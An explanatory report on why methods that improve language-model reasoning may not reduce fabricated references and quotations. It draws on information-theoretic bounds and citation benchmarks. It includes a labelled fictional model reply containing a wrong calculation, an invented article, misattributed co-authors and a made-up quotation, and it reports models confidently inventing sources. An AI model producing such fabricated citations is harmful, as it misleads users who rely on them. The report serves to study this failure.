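# Why Fixes for Reasoning Errors May Not Transfer to Fabricated Quotes and References

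## Three kinds of error and the fixes built for them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state false things as fact. This is usually called hallucination, and the term covers different kinds of error. A model may have every fact it needs and still draw the wrong conclusion. It may lack a fact and state a wrong one instead. Or it may cite an article that nobody wrote or quote words that nobody said. Developers have built methods to address the first two kinds of error, including rewards for sound reasoning and tools that look up facts. Whether a model that reasons better will also invent fewer sources depends on what causes each kind of error.

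The umbrella term "hallucination" is little help here because researchers disagree about what it means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from five leading conferences, all with the word in the title. It meant a confident or plausible error in 35% of them, any factual error in 40%, a departure from a supplied document in 21%, and a contradiction within an answer in 4%. So a method that reduces hallucination in one paper may have no effect on what another paper measured under the same name.

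### How a model writes a reference

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt (the user's question and any documents that came with it) and whatever it has already written in reply. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probabilities come from billions of numerical weights, which developers set by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A model's stored knowledge is what it can produce from those weights alone, without a search or a supplied document. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of systems that tie generated text to evidence, calls this knowledge parametric because the weights are also known as parameters.

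The weights contain no list of publications for the model to search. Suppose a reply has reached "Harlow and Pettit (2014)" in a reference list. In the training text, a string like that is nearly always followed by a title, then a journal, a volume and a page range. Tokens that begin a title therefore get a high probability, whether or not the weights hold anything about a work by Harlow and Pettit. The same happens with the journal after the title. The model generates each part based on the text before it, so the journal suits the title and the volume number suits the year.

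Language models tend to reproduce both the form and the content of famous works, but they may reproduce only the form of obscure ones. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reproduces papers with more than about 1,000 citations nearly verbatim. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. All three would pass as dissertations in the right field, but none has the right title or the right year, 2001.

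Kalai and colleagues think the cause of fabrication is statistical. In their account, fitting a model to language leaves it with errors on arbitrary facts, and most of the tests that developers later optimise for give a guess a better expected score than an admission of ignorance. They don't blame the procedure of generating text piece by piece, since people also produce one word at a time and nothing in the procedure stops a model from writing "I don't know the title" where the title should go. The reference format explains why an invented reference looks convincing, but not why the model offered one at all.

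### One invented answer, six faults

The following example is fiction, including the town, the people and the publications. A user is writing to the local council and asks for a short argument for keeping the library open on Sundays, with sources and a quotation. The user's message gives the accounts. Sunday opening costs £40,000 a year and brings 8,000 visits; weekday opening costs £200,000 and brings 50,000. The model replies:

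> Sunday is the library's best value because a Sunday visit costs the town less than a weekday one. The building has served residents since 1931. "Weekend Access and Library Use in Small Towns" (Harlow and Pettit, 2014, *Journal of Municipal Culture* 22(3), 145–161) found that Sunday hours attract people who never come on weekdays. "Sunday Hours" (Tebb, Olsen and Ward, 2009) showed that Sunday opening raises school grades. In Tebb's words, "a library shut on Sunday is shut to anyone with a job."

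In the story, Tebb's article exists and the one by Harlow and Pettit does not. Tebb wrote the article alone, and it compares the number of visits to a group of libraries before and after they began to open on Sundays.

The opening claim is a reasoning error, meaning a wrong conclusion drawn even though the prompt contained the necessary facts or the model had stated them correctly. A Sunday visit costs £5 and a weekday visit costs £4. A checker can catch the error with the prompt and a calculator.

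The wrong date is a different kind of error. The library opened in 1908, but the prompt does not mention this, so rechecking the argument would not reveal the mistake. The checker has to consult an outside record, such as the town archive, and that shows only that the date is wrong. To find out why, someone has to ask the same model again with different wording and settings. If the model ever answers 1908, the original answer was a misapplied-knowledge error. If the model never does, the original answer was a missing-knowledge error. This test comes from Kim and colleagues, who also ran experiments with it. The result depends on which wordings were tried, because another rewording can change the classification from missing to misapplied knowledge, but never the reverse.

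Harlow and Pettit's article is a fabricated reference, meaning that the cited work does not exist. To catch this kind of error, the checker searches for the title in bibliographic indexes. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, used four indexes (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar) to check references that models had supplied for passages from biomedical papers. Following a link without comparing titles is not enough. For example, one model in their test gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with a PubMed number that belongs to a paper on orthodontics.

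The Tebb entry is a distorted reference. The work is real, but Olsen and Ward did not write it. A title search finds the article, so a checker who only searches the title will accept the entry. To catch the error, the checker has to compare each field with the catalogue record, especially the author field. Among references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, Topaz and colleagues found that the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented. This may be because running text names first authors far more often than co-authors, though they did not test that.

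Human readers are poor at spotting invented citation details unaided. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed answers from a scholarly question-answering system that often got parts of valid references wrong. Hardly any mentioned invented details at first, and one who did had happened to see errors in their own name. Several more found them once they had a checklist that included this kind of error.

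The line between distortion and fabrication is partly a matter of convention. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) classes only 6.0% of faulty citations as outright fabrications and treats most of the others as imperfect copies of real works. Topaz and colleagues count a reference as fabricated whenever its title matches no indexed paper, which can include some garbled versions of real titles.

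Tebb never wrote the sentence about people with jobs, which makes it a fabricated quotation. A checker can't detect this from catalogue records and has to search the full text of the article for the words. If the model has instead altered a real quotation, an exact search fails just as it does for a pure invention, and only someone who reads the relevant passage can tell the two apart. Researchers have also studied quotation less than citation. Of the 134 papers that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, 75% aim to cite evidence and 13% to quote it.

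The remaining error concerns the school grades. Correcting the authors would not fix it, because an article that counts visits does not show that anyone's grades went up. This is an error of support, in which a real source or quotation does not bear out the claim it is attached to. To find it, a checker must read the claim alongside the source and judge whether the source supports it, which often takes expertise in the subject. Topaz and colleagues did not check for support, so a reference that passed every check in their study could still fail to support the claim it was cited for.

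These types can overlap. A model that fabricates a reference may simply lack a fact (the record of a suitable article) and fill the gap with something plausible. Existing classifications divide errors in roughly similar ways. *HAD* (2025), for instance, separates errors of recall, errors of inference and fabricated entities, though its inference errors also include mix-ups between people or periods. But a classification describes how errors look in the text, and two errors that look different may have the same cause. Testing whether a fix for one also reduces the other is a more direct way to check for a shared cause.

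### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Some researchers wanted a more exact word than "hallucination" and chose "confabulation", but they use it for different things. In medicine, it means false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that controls the randomness in choosing tokens. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. The paper explicitly excludes systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them.

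Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" only for a confident error that persists under every wording and setting they try. If any of these yields the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. (People answer "two", though they know it was Noah.) By this rule the sotorasib answer is a semantic illusion and not a confabulation, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. A popular misconception that a model repeats every time is a confabulation for Kim and colleagues but not for Farquhar and colleagues.

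Some errors satisfy both definitions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. The error is arbitrary, and it is also persistent if no rewording of the question produces the true date. Cases like this may be why *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* combines the two senses, describing confabulation as an answer that is inconsistent because the model lacks sufficient knowledge. That inference is unsafe, since an answer can vary when the model has the knowledge and stay the same when it doesn't. From here on, this report replaces "confabulation" with "missing-knowledge error" and "misapplied-knowledge error", which are clumsier terms but distinguish the cases.

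### Four fixes and their targets

Process rewards score each step of a model's reasoning during training, whereas outcome rewards score only the final answer. Researchers designed process rewards to reduce reasoning errors, including faulty steps that outcome rewards miss because the final answer is still correct.

Reasoning effort is the amount of text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, and developers can increase it through training or a setting. Increasing it is also meant to reduce reasoning errors, especially in problems with many steps, such as those in mathematics and programming.

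Calibration training aims to make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right, usually with scoring rules that penalize confident mistakes heavily. It targets confident wrong answers where the model lacks knowledge, and is often paired with abstention training, which teaches the model to decline to answer or say that the answer is not known.

Retrieval fetches documents or database records for the model to use when it answers, without changing the model's weights. It mainly addresses missing knowledge. Schreieder and colleagues point out that standard retrieval does not produce references by itself, so developers have to add a mechanism that links the model's text to the documents.

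An example from Kalai and colleagues suggests why a fix for one kind of error may not work on another. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out letter by letter and arrived at 1. The extra steps could help because the letters were in the prompt, whereas a question about the title of an obscure dissertation doesn't contain the information needed to answer it.

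### What counts as transfer

A fix built for one kind of error transfers if it also lowers the rate of another kind while the model still answers as often as before. The last condition matters because any model can reduce its errors by answering less. A model that replied "I don't know" to every request would never fabricate a reference, but it would be useless to someone who needs a real one.

In the results of Topaz and colleagues, which of two Anthropic models looks more reliable depends on whether refusals are in the denominator. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models tested, at 10.2% of all responses, but it declined 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its responses were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, declined fewer than 3% of requests and fabricated 13.0%.

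Excluding refusals from the error rate can also mislead. If a model declines the obscure requests and answers only the easy ones, its error rate per answer can fall even though it has become no better at producing any single reference. The cleanest test is to run the same model on the same requests before and after the fix, and report correct, false and declined answers separately.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title as the paper by Kalai and colleagues, reports how often two models answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Because these are different models, the change can't be attributed to any particular fix, but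 the comparison does show the benefit of abstaining. Wrong answers fell by 49 percentage points, a large gain for anyone who would have believed them, while correct answers fell by two. The equivalent for references would be an assistant that leaves a gap where it used to put an invented article. That would be useful, but only a partial transfer, because the user would still have no source.

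## Theory: what reasoning can and cannot recover

The argument against transfer starts from two tasks in the library letter, only one of which can be done by reasoning. The user's message gives the cost of Sunday opening and the number of visits, so a model can divide one by the other to get the cost per visit. It can't calculate the page on which Tebb's article begins, because an editor put the article where there was room. Even someone who knew everything about Sunday opening would have to look the number up. If a model's weights don't hold that number, better reasoning can't recover it.

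### The information bound

Information theory gives an exact version of this argument. Let T be the true reference, W the model's weights, P the prompt and Y everything the model writes, including any reasoning before the answer. The model computes Y from W and P, plus random draws that have no connection with T. Without outside input, the following then holds:

I(T; Y) ≤ I(T; W, P)

I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. Its unit is the bit, which is enough to halve a list of equally likely possibilities. The formula is a case of the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a record cannot add information about the thing recorded. So a model's output can carry no more information about the true reference than its weights and prompt together contain.

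Suppose Tebb's article could begin on any of 1,024 pages, all equally likely. Identifying the right one takes ten bits of information. If the weights and prompt contain none of those bits, a guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, however long the model reasons first. If they contain seven bits, enough to narrow the list to eight pages, a model that reasons perfectly could find those eight but would then have to guess among them.

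This limit doesn't apply to deduction, because the figures in the prompt already determine the cost of a Sunday visit. Some details of a reference are also partly deducible. If a journal publishes one volume a year and a model has learned that volume 22 came out in 2014, it can work out that an article from 2011 is in volume 19. It can't work out page ranges or co-authors this way, because they follow no such rule.

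Retrieval raises the limit because the retrieved documents become part of P. Without retrieval, the limit depends on how much information the weights hold, which the inequality does not specify.

### Facts that appear once in training

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) worked out how often a model should get facts wrong when its training text barely covers them. They separate systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, from arbitrary ones, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn the rule behind systematic facts and apply it to numbers that weren't in its training text, but it can't infer an arbitrary fact from text that doesn't mention it.

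Their estimate uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a sample contains ten statements about birthdays, with five about Ann's, three about Ben's, one about Carl's and one about Dina's. Two of the ten are about someone mentioned only once, so the chance that the next statement is about someone new is roughly 20%. A calibrated model, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, gives each kind of statement as much probability as it has in real text, so about 20% of its birthday statements will be about people it has no data on. For each of those people, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

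Kalai and colleagues reached the same result in 2025 by a more general route, which also covers prompts and answers of "I don't know". They compare writing valid statements with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and false. The test set for sorting is half valid text and half false statements picked at random. Any language model can serve as the sorter: if it gives a statement more than a certain probability, count the statement as valid. They then prove that

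error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

where V/E is the ratio of valid to false statements, usually tiny, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. If a calibrated model sorts 10% of the test set wrongly, at least about 20% of what it writes will be false.

A model can be bad at sorting valid outputs from invalid ones for different reasons, and reasoning helps with only some of them. The model may be a poor fit for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model can use only "out of", so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. A model that can use the whole sentence avoids the error, and they explain DeepSeek-R1's improvement at counting letters the same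 way. The other reason is that the facts are arbitrary, in which case a better sorting method doesn't help.

For arbitrary facts the floor under the error rate becomes

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with at least 99% probability. Here N is the number of training statements, s is the share of them that are the only one on their subject, and E is the number of wrong answers available per question. Suppose a billion training statements each give one birthday and s is 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term takes off half a percentage point and the third takes off another half. A perfectly calibrated model would still be wrong at least 19% of the time. With a million statements the third term grows to 12 points and the floor drops to about 8%. And if δ reaches 20 points, the floor disappears.

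That last case matters because the bound covers base models, which have only been through the first stage of training on a large body of text. Later training usually makes models less calibrated in this sense and can teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem also assumes that the training data has no errors and that each question has one correct answer, which is drawn at random from the possible ones and can be written in only one way.

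*Innovation* (2026) proves a related bound that does not require the model to be calibrated. It concerns the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. However the model was trained, most of that probability must fall on false statements if true ones are rare and no unseen statement is much likelier to be true than the rest. For instance, if at most one unseen reference in 1,000 is real and all are equally likely to be real, there is a 95% chance that at least 98% of the probability the model gives to unseen references falls on fake ones.

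Famous papers don't meet the theorems' once-seen condition. A paper with thousands of citations appears in thousands of reference lists, so a model has had many chances to learn its title and authors. Obscure papers fit better because their details are just as arbitrary and far fewer documents repeat them. But Kalai and Vempala doubt that even obscure papers appear only once, since authors list them on CVs and several indexes carry the same record. They conclude that there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles", and suspect that models lack the capacity to hold them all. So, at least for references, the once-seen bound supports the argument against transfer less than it first appears to. It may apply better to single details, such as a page range that appears only in the publisher's record, though nobody seems to have counted how often such details appear.

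### Limited room in the weights

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, model a memory with limited capacity that must tell a few true statements from a huge number of plausible false ones, with no pattern to help. They prove that when the memory is too small, the best strategy is to give high confidence to some false statements, even with perfect training data, and that neither forgetting facts nor abstaining does better.

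*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model holds b bits per true statement and accepts every true one, it must also accept at least a share 2^−b of the false ones. With four bits, that is one in 16. With the same four bits, a stricter threshold that accepts only half of the true statements lowers the minimum to one in 1,024. These rates are per false statement, and false references vastly outnumber real ones, so even a low rate lets many through.

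Xu and colleagues also consider a model that has to learn rules as well as facts. Both are stored in the same weights, so learning more rules may leave less room for arbitrary facts. In their controlled experiments, adding training examples that combined several facts did not reliably make a model better at telling single true facts from false ones, although the competition affected larger models less. This suggests that training for reasoning could in principle make recall worse, which is a stronger claim than the argument against transfer needs. It is unclear how much this matters for a large commercial model.

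*HalluGuard* (2026) also treats the two sources of error separately. It bounds the total risk of hallucination by the sum of a term for flaws in what the model has learned and a term for instability during generation, which grows with the length of the text. In this bound, reducing the second term to zero leaves the first unchanged. Because it is only an upper bound, it doesn't show that real errors divide so neatly.

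### How errors compound across a reference

A reference is fully correct only if every field is right. If a reference has six fields (authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages), each is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.9^6, or 53%. Another 35% of references would have exactly one wrong field, so most of the faulty ones would be distorted rather than fabricated. To get 90% of references fully right, a model would need 98.3% accuracy on each field.

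Errors compound along a chain of reasoning in the same way. But a model can recheck each step against the premises, while the prompt contains nothing it can use to recheck a page number.

Independence is a poor assumption, though. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for entries in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. They scored nine fields and found 83.6% of them correct. They also found that 50.9% of entries were fully correct, whereas independent errors would have left between 18% and 23% fully correct, depending on how one counts fields that don't apply to a given paper.

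Errors in a reference cluster. When the author or year was wrong, the journal and the DOI (a permanent identifier for the paper) were usually wrong too. This is partly because a model sometimes copies the record of the wrong paper or the wrong version, and partly because some papers are easier than others to get right in every field. The three models had web search switched on, so these figures show how errors group together but don't measure how much information the models' weights hold.

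The clustering of errors within a reference partly supports the argument and partly weakens it. A model that starts with a false author and title will go on to generate a journal and volume that fit them, so the whole reference is invented. But if the weights do hold the record, getting the first fields right may help the model recall the others, and one improvement in recall could correct several errors at once.

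### Knowledge that a model holds but does not produce

Under the information bound, a model can't express more information than it holds, but it may express less. There is good evidence that models do express less, which leaves some information for reasoning to recover.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three small open models roughly 1,700 questions, including who wrote a given book, and drew 1,000 answers to each. They trained a simple classifier on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the numbers a model computes internally. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score based on the model's output probabilities, with an average relative improvement of 40%. In 9% of the questions, it put the true answer first even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 tries, so the fact was in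 the weights but ordinary sampling did not bring it out.

Larger models seem to store nearly all the facts in some domains. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage before it on the original page. By this measure the strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to answer direct questions about a quarter to a third of them. When allowed to reason first, the models recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to give directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not stored.

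Those figures fit the information bound well, with two reservations. First, the leading passage in the prompt may alone narrow down the answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to remove facts that a model could guess. Second, Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, so a model that holds 98% of these facts may hold a much smaller share of the page ranges in municipal journals.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two mechanisms by which reasoning helps with questions that have no steps. One is that the extra tokens give the model more computation with which to use what is in its weights. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. The repeated sentence contains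 no information about any answer, so the gain must have come from the weights.

The other mechanism is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the one it needs. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered immediately, but the right one after listing the kings in order. The same might work for references, if recalling an author's other articles helps a model recall the right one.

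Reasoning can also go wrong, because the related facts come from the same weights as the answer. The model's final answers were right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the facts and the answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. A model that invents two earlier articles by Tebb may be less likely to recall the real one.

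By default, models don't reason in the best way for recall, but *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

### Recognising a false reference

Reasoning could also help if a model can recognise a false reference more easily than it can recall a true one. The bounds above suggest that a model might store enough information to reject most false references but far too little to write the correct ones. In the earlier example, a starting page alone took ten bits, and a full reference takes many more. By the formula of Xu and colleagues, four bits per real reference could be enough to reject 15 out of 16 false ones.

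In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) saw this gap emerge during training. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and repeatedly tested whether each model could produce the answer and whether it could judge a proposed one. In every model family, the ability to judge came first. With too little exposure to a fact, a model could do neither. With more it could judge, and with more still it could usually do both. Commercial models showed the same stages on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which differ in how much people write about them. The open models had instructions to reason before answering, so reasoning alone did not enable them to produce answers they could only judge.

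An earlier paper, *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), tested this idea on references by asking models questions about works they had cited, such as who wrote them. The models often gave inconsistent author lists for invented works but often recalled who wrote the real ones. A model that ran this check on itself could drop many of its invented references without consulting an outside source.

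Such a check leaves the user mostly with gaps. Suppose a model gives one reference for each of 100 requests, and 20 of the references are real. If the check accepts every real reference and one in 16 false ones, the user gets 20 real references, five false ones and 75 gaps. The share of false references among those given falls from 80% to 20%, but the user has no more real sources than before.

Trying again doesn't necessarily supply missing information. If the weights don't hold the true reference, each new attempt is another invention with a one in 16 chance of passing the model's check. After 11 independent attempts, it is more likely than not that at least one has passed. A model that retries until a reference looks right will therefore end up with a false one that it has checked.

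Real checks may well do worse than this. The same weights write a title and check it, so a model that gives an invented title enough probability to write it may also accept it when checking. Davidson and colleagues found a related weakness in models they had retrained on a changed fact. The models gave only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

### What the theory predicts

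Put together, these results make the effect of reasoning depend on what the weights hold about the work in question.

| What the weights hold | Reference without extra reasoning | Expected effect of extra reasoning, without search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full record, easy to produce | Usually correct | Little, since there is little to fix |
| The full record, hard to produce | Often wrong | More correct references |
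| Enough to recognise a false reference, too little to write the true one | Usually wrong | Fewer false references and more gaps, if the model abstains |
| Next to nothing | Wrong | Almost none |

As a rough rule, reasoning should help with well-known works and do little for obscure ones, but fame is only a proxy for whether the model has stored the reference. In the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for the least-visited pages and 11.3 for the most-visited, because the model already produced most of the popular facts directly. Reasoning should likewise help most with references to works that are known well enough to be stored in the weights but not well enough for the model to produce them without reasoning. How well known those works are has to be measured, and counts of errors by number of citations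 give some idea of it.

Reasoning should also help more with titles and first authors, which many documents repeat, than with page ranges and later authors. After a reasoning fix, a model could therefore cite more real works but still get their details wrong, producing fewer fabricated references but more distorted ones.

The third row of the table depends on what the model does when it identifies a reference as doubtful. It could still give the reference, because the usual tests reward guessing even when the model can reason or search. Kalai and colleagues therefore want tests to state a penalty for wrong answers.

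Finally, as a model reasons for longer without search, its accuracy on references should level off at or below what its weights and prompt support, and outside documents should raise it again. Levelling off alone would be weak evidence for the theory, because longer reasoning can stop helping for other reasons. In the experiment with "Let me think.", for example, very long runs of filler did worse than moderate ones. A stronger test would use works whose references a model cannot complete under any wording of the prompt, even when the prompt contains the text around the citation. If reasoning alone regularly produced the right authors and pages for those works, then either the prompts had failed to elicit knowledge that the weights held or the details were less arbitrary than the theory assumes.

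## Counts of fabricated references in model tests and published papers

If stored knowledge limits what a model can cite, models should fabricate most when the suitable works are obscure or recent, and small models should fabricate more than large ones. Counts of real and fabricated references mostly fit this prediction. They are weaker evidence on whether better reasoning reduces fabrication, because models that reason better also tend to be larger and newer.

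### Twenty-six models without web search

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models from eight developers to supply it. The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026 and had no web search. The missing reference was real in 19 of the passages. In the other 50, it was a fabrication that Topaz and colleagues had found in print, so there was no original paper to name. Any real paper counted as an acceptable answer, because the test did not check whether it supported the passage.

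Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabrications, meaning the title matched no indexed paper. Another 30.9% named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, 12.0% named a real paper without a working identifier, and 1.7% were refusals. Only 14.9% were correct in every bibliographic field, partly because nearly half of the references with a working identifier had the wrong authors.

The 50 passages also suggest that the models mostly made up new references rather than repeating false ones they had picked up from published papers. The titles bore little resemblance to those of the published fabrications, and only 0.1% of the identifiers matched.

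For every developer with models of several sizes in the test, the smallest model had the lowest share of references with a working identifier. The share was 13.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.6% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 2.2% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, it rose from 0.9% with 8 billion weights to 12.9% with 235 billion. We would expect this pattern if limited storage were the cause, because larger models have more room for facts. But larger models usually reason better too, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

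The five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses, well below the overall rate. Their rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 71.4% for Mistral Small, and without Mistral Small the average would be about 24%.

Naming a real paper and getting its details right seem to be partly separate abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave a real paper with a working identifier almost equally often (76.6% and 77.6%). Within those references, Sonnet 4.5 got the authors right 28.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for Opus 4.6.

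### Reasoning models in the same test

Training a model to reason is not enough to make it good at references. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, fabricated 33.6% of its responses. That was the sixth-lowest rate of the 26 models, and lower than the 43.9% of DeepSeek-V3.1, which came out seven months later. But OpenAI's two gpt-oss models also reason before they answer, and gpt-oss-120b fabricated 78.6% and gpt-oss-20b 89.2%. Both rates were higher than the 61.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which came out in March 2023, before developers trained chatbots to reason in this way.

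This comparison can't show whether reasoning helps at all. DeepSeek-R1 is several times larger than gpt-oss-120b and learned from different data, so it may have done better simply because it had stored more papers. Topaz and colleagues don't report how much each model reasoned, and they don't compare any model with and without reasoning. The gpt-oss models might have done even worse without it, and DeepSeek-R1 might have done just as well.

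The results for OpenAI's main models are more suggestive. GPT-4o, from May 2024, fabricated 35.9% of its responses, GPT-4.1 fabricated 38.1%, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, fabricated 36.4%. Over those 19 months, OpenAI's models became far better at mathematics and programming, but their fabrication rate hardly changed. This is perhaps the test's best evidence of failed transfer, but it is weak because GPT-5.2 may have answered with little or no reasoning. Its author lists did improve, from 29.8% correct to 59.7%. GPT-5.5, four months later, fabricated only 14.5%. Better reasoning could be the cause, but so could more stored knowledge or, as Topaz and colleagues point out for newer models generally, more recent training data.

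### What Claude Opus 4.8 gained by declining

For every 100 requests, Claude Opus 4.8 gave roughly 35 real papers with working identifiers, three real papers without them, and ten fabricated references. It declined the other 52.

Claude Opus 4.6, released three months earlier, declined almost none of the 100 requests. It gave about 78 real papers with working identifiers and 18 or 19 fabrications (18.6% of its answers). Per 100 requests, the newer model produced about eight fewer fabrications but also 43 fewer usable references, or about five for each fabrication avoided.

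Fabrications made up 21.3% of the answers Opus 4.8 gave when it didn't decline, a slightly larger share than for Opus 4.6. The share should have been smaller if Opus 4.8 had declined mainly where it would otherwise have invented something. This is only a rough comparison, because the models differ and so do their numbers of responses (382 and 933), but it gives no sign that Opus 4.8 declined the right requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only other model to decline often, refused 14.9% of requests and still fabricated 38% of its answers. GPT-5.5 declined almost nothing and fabricated about 15% of its answers.

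Someone preparing a court filing might accept that trade, since one invented source can do more harm than five gaps, but it isn't transfer.

### What different studies count as fabricated

Two other large tests included DeepSeek-V3.1 and found much lower rates of false references. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, by M. Z. Naser, covers ten models and four fields, and gives rates under a strict and a loose rule for matching a reference to a real paper. The table shows the share of false references for models that appear in more than one test.

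| Model | Topaz and colleagues | *GhostCite* | Naser, strict | Naser, loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.9% | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.1% | 45.8% | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81.4% | not tested | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.4% | not tested | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7% | not tested | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The difference is partly due to the task. Topaz and colleagues asked for one reference to fit a particular passage, whereas a model asked to list papers on a broad topic can give the ones it recalls most accurately.

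The rest comes from how the studies define a fabricated reference. *GhostCite* compares only titles, so a real title with invented authors counts as valid. Naser gives each reference up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and the strict rule counts any score below 80 as a hallucination. A reference with a perfect title but the wrong authors and year gets 60, so a distorted reference can count as false. The loose rule lowers the threshold to 65. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found 71 of them to be real. The strict rates therefore include many distorted references as well as fabricated ones.

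Even the ranking of models differs between tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 did far better than Llama 4 Scout in the test by Topaz and colleagues, but worse in Naser's test, under both rules.

Some references can't be confirmed as either real or fabricated. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, classified references that partly matched a record as "unresolved". With an ordinary prompt, 28% of GPT-4o's references were fabrications by their rule and 48% were unresolved, so a study with only two classes could have reported a fabrication rate anywhere from 28% to 76%. When they checked 35 unresolved references by hand, 16 were fabrications, four were real, and 15 remained unresolved.

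Technical failures can also inflate a rate. In an audit of five models on orthodontic questions, *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* reports that 74.2% of references were missing when only completed searches are counted. Counting failed searches as missing references raises the figure to 89.8%.

A set of references can also have a low fabrication rate but a high error rate. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* covers 2,736 references on orthopaedic questions. Of these, 7.1% were fabricated, only 49.3% had no errors, and 30.7% had an error in the title. Some of the references with title errors would also have counted as fabrications under a rule that depends on matching titles.

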